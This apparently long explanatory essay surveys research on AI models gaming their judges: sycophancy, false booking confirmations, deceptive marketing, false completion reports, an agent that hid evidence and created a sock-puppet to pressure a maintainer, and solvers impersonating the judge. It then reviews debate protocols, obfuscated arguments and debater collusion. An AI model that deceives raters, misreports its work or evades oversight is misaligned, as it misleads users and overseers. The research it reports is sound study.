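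A chatbot can present a different entry to every judge, which few other contestants can do. A paper, for example, has to satisfy all its reviewers with the same text. Tailoring replies to each judge also makes the problem hard to find. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. The researchers assumed the 2% figure rather than estimating it. But OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the spring of 2025, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of that would be 10 million.

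Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. The first was to mix in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it would have reassured a developer who relied on them. The second was to have another AI model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot talked users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to flag.

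Paid raters are harder to game in this way because the model usually has no information about them. It can benefit from weaknesses that raters share, but it can't pick out the gullible ones.

The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic, and they chose settings in which they expected trouble. When they asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so it can't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

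### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

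OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests mostly gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction.

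The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI had just adjusted the training to make people like it more. The experts applied a different standard, so their doubts were worth more than another favourable result from users. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised that such doubts could block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

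This is the clearest case of gaming in a widely used product, but the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A company that uses AI to write its advertising doesn't need raters, because it can see from its customers' choices which version sells best. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two versions and picked the one they preferred.

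El and Zou trained each model on the winning version, and in one method also on the audience's comments. They compared it with the untrained model on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to check for false claims. The table shows the results of the method that used comments.

| Task | Model | Share of votes won against untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
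|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The models were told to stay truthful, but false claims became more common in five of the six cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

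El and Zou stress relative increases, which make the changes look larger. They report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, which means that posts with false claims went from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from models trained by different methods. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the two goals don't always conflict.

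Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience chose them 55.9% of the time, so it predicted human taste well in that task. Only about three more pitches in 1,024 contained a false claim after training, far too few to explain a gain of six percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the checker to flag.

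Campaign messages also became more populist by the checker's standard. One candidate's vague defence of the Constitution turned into an attack on the "radical progressive left". A voter might sincerely prefer the sharper message, so this change is harder to classify as gaming than an invented death toll.

### Reporting success

Models now carry out long tasks on their own, and users often read a model's report without checking the work. A report of success pleases the user whether or not it is true, as with the false booking confirmations.

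A report can also mislead by not mentioning something that blocked the work, such as a missing file. Such an omission can earn the same approval as a false claim and is harder to spot.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a wider tendency in current models, "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. The essay presents this as speculation and attributes much of the behaviour to a jumble of motives rather than one consistent aim.

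In October 2026 Arena added an alignment index to its rankings. According to IT之家, it measures whether models do things users didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely say they have finished a task. Arena calls the last of these "deceptive completion". On the preliminary list, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

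The index addresses a weakness in Arena's ordinary votes, since a user who believes a false report will probably vote for the model that wrote it. But a model can do well on false completion and still leave out obstacles, because it can omit them without claiming to have finished. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so it would help if outsiders could check how Arena decides that a report is false.

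Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper with the robot hand, gave a much broader warning in Toronto in November 2026. He and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

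His example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was acting as a judge, and the false user's argument resembles the supportive messages that reviewers posted on behalf of authors in the ISCA case. However, the example doesn't show that training on human ratings caused the behaviour.

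In an interview a few days later, Christiano was more optimistic about the near future of grading. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for known tricks will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. His forecast depends on how quickly models become more capable, which none of the experiments on misled raters measures.

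### Where the comparison with contests weakens

Developers can retrain a model that games its judges, a power that conferences and contest organisers don't have over authors and contestants. OpenAI built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to use. Tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

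Developers can also look inside the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated and released a model that its original makers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had investigated the original model earlier that year, and three discovered its aim. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. However, the successful teams knew there was something to find, which a developer checking an ordinary model doesn't know.

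These powers help only if the developer uses the right test. Once a company retrains its models to pass a test, Goodhart's law applies to that test too. In the booking experiment, removing false confirmations from the training data led the model to avoid complaints in a subtler way. A score of zero on a company's own test is good evidence about the behaviour it covers, but much weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has thought to test.

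Training also differs from most contests because the same model can be both contestant and judge. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the chatbot in training and also played the user who rated it. In the setting where users asked for advice about risky actions, GPT-4o-mini played the user, filtered the training data and scored most of the results. Because copies of a model make the same mistakes, an error can get past several apparent checks at once, as it can when reviewers consult the same model. This can happen without the coordination that a collusion ring needs.

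A shared weakness is easier to study in an AI judge than in a human one, because a developer can show the AI judge a thousand slightly different versions of the same answer and see what sways it.

The comparison is weakest when the contestant knows more than any judge, because measuring quality requires someone who can become a careful and fully informed judge. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges only needed more time, since people without a time limit had settled the right answers. In the booking task, seeing the tool's error message would have helped judges, but more time wouldn't have.

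Some answers may be too hard for any available judge to assess, however much time and information the judge has. Field quotes Hinton, who compares the problem to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", though the real difference in intelligence could be much greater. Formal proof checkers can verify some mathematics, but no such checker exists for a business strategy or a medical opinion. If raters can't find the error in such an answer, training will reward the answer as if it were right.

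## Can contestants be made to expose each other's errors?

A judge who can't find an error may still recognise it when a rival points it out. Debate is a way of training AI models that relies on this. Two systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and each gains only what the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest rules:

1. Both debaters receive a question and state an answer. They may give the same one.
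2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

The two debaters are usually copies of one model, which can answer questions without a debate after training. The main difference from ordinary RLHF is that the rater also hears from an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes.

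The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can attack any part of a liar's story and needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues gave reasons to expect this but said that only experiments could show whether it holds for any particular kind of question.

### One disputed step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 32. The answer is 11, but debater A says 12. To defend this total, A must say how many primes each half of the range contains, and debater B picks the half it disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

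| Range in dispute | A's count | A's count for each half | Half that B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 27 |

Since 27 is 3 × 9, it isn't prime and A loses. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check whether one number was prime. If A had put the extra prime somewhere else, B could still have found it, because a wrong total requires a wrong count for at least one half. If A had said 11 and counted each half correctly, B would have had no wrong count to pick. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first million numbers needs only 20 rounds.

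Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result in which the judge is a computer program that can make only quick checks. Such a judge can confirm a single answer if it comes with a proof that is easy to check, as a completed sudoku does. A debate lets the judge settle any question that a computer could answer using a moderate amount of memory (a class of problems called PSPACE), even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and the researchers present it only as an analogy for debates before people.

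They also ran a small test in which the judge, an image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with the debaters' pixels when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time.

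### What dishonest debaters did

Human debaters have many more ways to avoid committing themselves. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI held in late 2019 about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other could use any means to defend a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

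*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the tactics the dishonest side used to win debates and the rule changes then introduced to stop them.

| Dishonest move | Rule that answered it |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
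| Changing the meaning of an ambiguous claim | Cross-examination |
| Raising the same question again and again | Choosing the next question costs a little of the debater's score |
| Claiming 99.99% confidence when 98% is justified | The score rewards accurate probabilities |

Cross-examination dealt with arguments that exploited ambiguous terms. In one example, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater chose the ice alone if the honest one disputed the increase in displacement, and the ice and air together if the honest one disputed the last step.

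Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. That copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says the iceberg is the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from that definition to the spilling water. If it says the iceberg includes the air, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team suggested using a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

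### Arguments that nobody can check

One dishonest strategy still worked under all these rules. B won the prime-number debate because it knew at every step which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the error.

Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

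1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to dispute. The dishonest side can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, only one of them false, and an opponent who disputes a step at random has less than one chance in a thousand of finding it.

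The opponent can still say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the two cases would look nearly the same to the judge. As far as the team could tell, flawed arguments of this kind were possible for every physics question they had studied. An expert may know from long experience with similar problems that the conclusion is wrong, but that doesn't help to locate the false step or convince a layperson that one exists.

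Barnes and Christiano had no remedy, and concluded that a judge can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. A judge could instead check every step, as Lean does with a formal proof, but then the debate would save no effort.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. Their method avoids obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which can be very long. Two years later they and three other researchers proposed a way to keep debates short, prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two sides different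 jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The next round splits that claim in the same way, and a human judge checks the last one.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The estimator therefore only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, even if it can't find the false step.

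Suppose an obfuscated argument rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the conclusion is false. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

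Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average, so obfuscation no longer gives an advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed rises exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

The estimator can also use doubt against an honest prover. If a correct conclusion needs ten true claims, a little doubt about each of them can make it look improbable. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof that fails if any one of its steps fails is much less stable. The protocol rejects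 a correct answer that has no stable argument behind it. This is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but it may exclude many useful answers.

The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it relies on, and that training finds strategies close to the best ones. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* tested the protocol by training language models on questions about long texts, with rewards designed to match the theory. According to its title, the incentives still went wrong.

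### Does debate make judges more accurate?

In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had debaters argue for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages from a test called QuALITY. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same test but hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the researchers had hired half of New York University's debate team. Software checked that the quotations were real, so debaters could choose misleading ones but couldn't invent them. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. Judges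 were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again hiding the story from the judges. They compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered without help.

| Judge | No help | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
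| Language models | 48% | 76% |

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used AI judges and added questions about mathematics, code and logic. Debate still beat consultancy. Its results were weaker when the debaters had no secret text, and it then did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

Hidden information probably explains much of this pattern. A judge who can't see the story starts close to guessing, so each certified quotation is useful evidence even if the arguments around it are poor. The honest debater can usually find a quotation that the liar can't explain away. When the judge and debaters all see the same mathematics problem, the debaters can offer only reasoning, which adds little for a judge who can't follow it.

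Irving and colleagues had suggested using hidden information as a stand-in for superior intelligence, because few AI systems in 2018 could outthink a person. The stand-in is imperfect because a judge can check a quotation at a glance but may be unable to check a clever inference.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. A persuasive adviser who is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than no adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that shows that adding an opponent helps, but not that debate is better than no advice at all.

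Two more recent studies tested debate without a hidden text. One of them, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used problems with checkable answers. A summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that debate beat consultancy once the AI judge was above a certain level of ability. For debate to help, a judge therefore has to be able to follow the argument but still need help.

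Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People's accuracy in choosing between two statements rose from 41.3% before they read a debate to 57.6% afterward. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

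The gain is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had recruited many people with false beliefs about the topic. If reading a debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% was only about nine points above the consultancy group's.

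Combining judges' votes, with more weight for confident members of the group, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. AI judges gave mixed results. Among those without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### Training models to debate

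In most of these experiments, researchers told models that were already trained to argue. The original proposal was to train models through debate, but early attempts at this failed to make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, with models that learned by debating copies of themselves.

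A more demanding test is whether debate stops a model from gaming its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

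Without a critic, the model soon learned to game the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy reached a peak and stayed there. The peaks were close, at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Staying at the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

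The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, much as Arena does. The model learned to game this judge even faster than the one that saw a single solution.

### Do judges reward eloquence?

The critic learned to game the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, but it still used bold type and emphatic language. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

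In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They argue that it doesn't matter if the critic lies, because developers will use only the solver's first answer, and debate works if training makes those answers more accurate. They accept that the question remains open, because a word limit that stops bluster may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

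Khan and colleagues' experiment addresses the worry about eloquence more directly. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, presumably because persuasiveness helped the side with the better evidence more than it helped the liar. But those debaters had certified quotations. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers separately rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever it was, and the critic learned slowly. When they asked the same model to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this accurately. It was therefore much better at recognising a wrong solution than at convincing the judge.

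Judges can also reject true arguments because of what they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, choosing better ones or taking a majority vote. Carro and colleagues' results give some support to voting, though a vote can't help when most judges share a false belief.

### Could the two debaters cooperate?

Two copies of one model might agree to hide an error from the judge. Collusion in peer review benefits both partners because both can get their papers accepted. In a debate, however, the rewards always add up to the same total, so a critic that stays silent about an error loses points to its opponent. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then be rewarded for telling the same lie.

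This argument assumes that each copy cares only about its score in the debate. Two copies that both wanted to avoid human control, for instance, might give up points to protect that aim. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that systems which are already misaligned could easily collude, and they don't claim that debate would make an already hostile model safe. They argue that developers should start debate training before a model has such aims, so that every round rewards it for exposing the other copy.

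Some evidence suggests that training can overcome simple instructions to misbehave. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training with a critic restored its accuracy to roughly the usual peak, because correct solutions won more often. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the solver still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned.

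Two copies of a model also tend to miss the same mistakes, even when they aren't cooperating. The judge may then take no objection from the critic as a sign that the answer is correct. Training the solver and critic as separate networks would double the memory needed, and might not help if both started from the same model.
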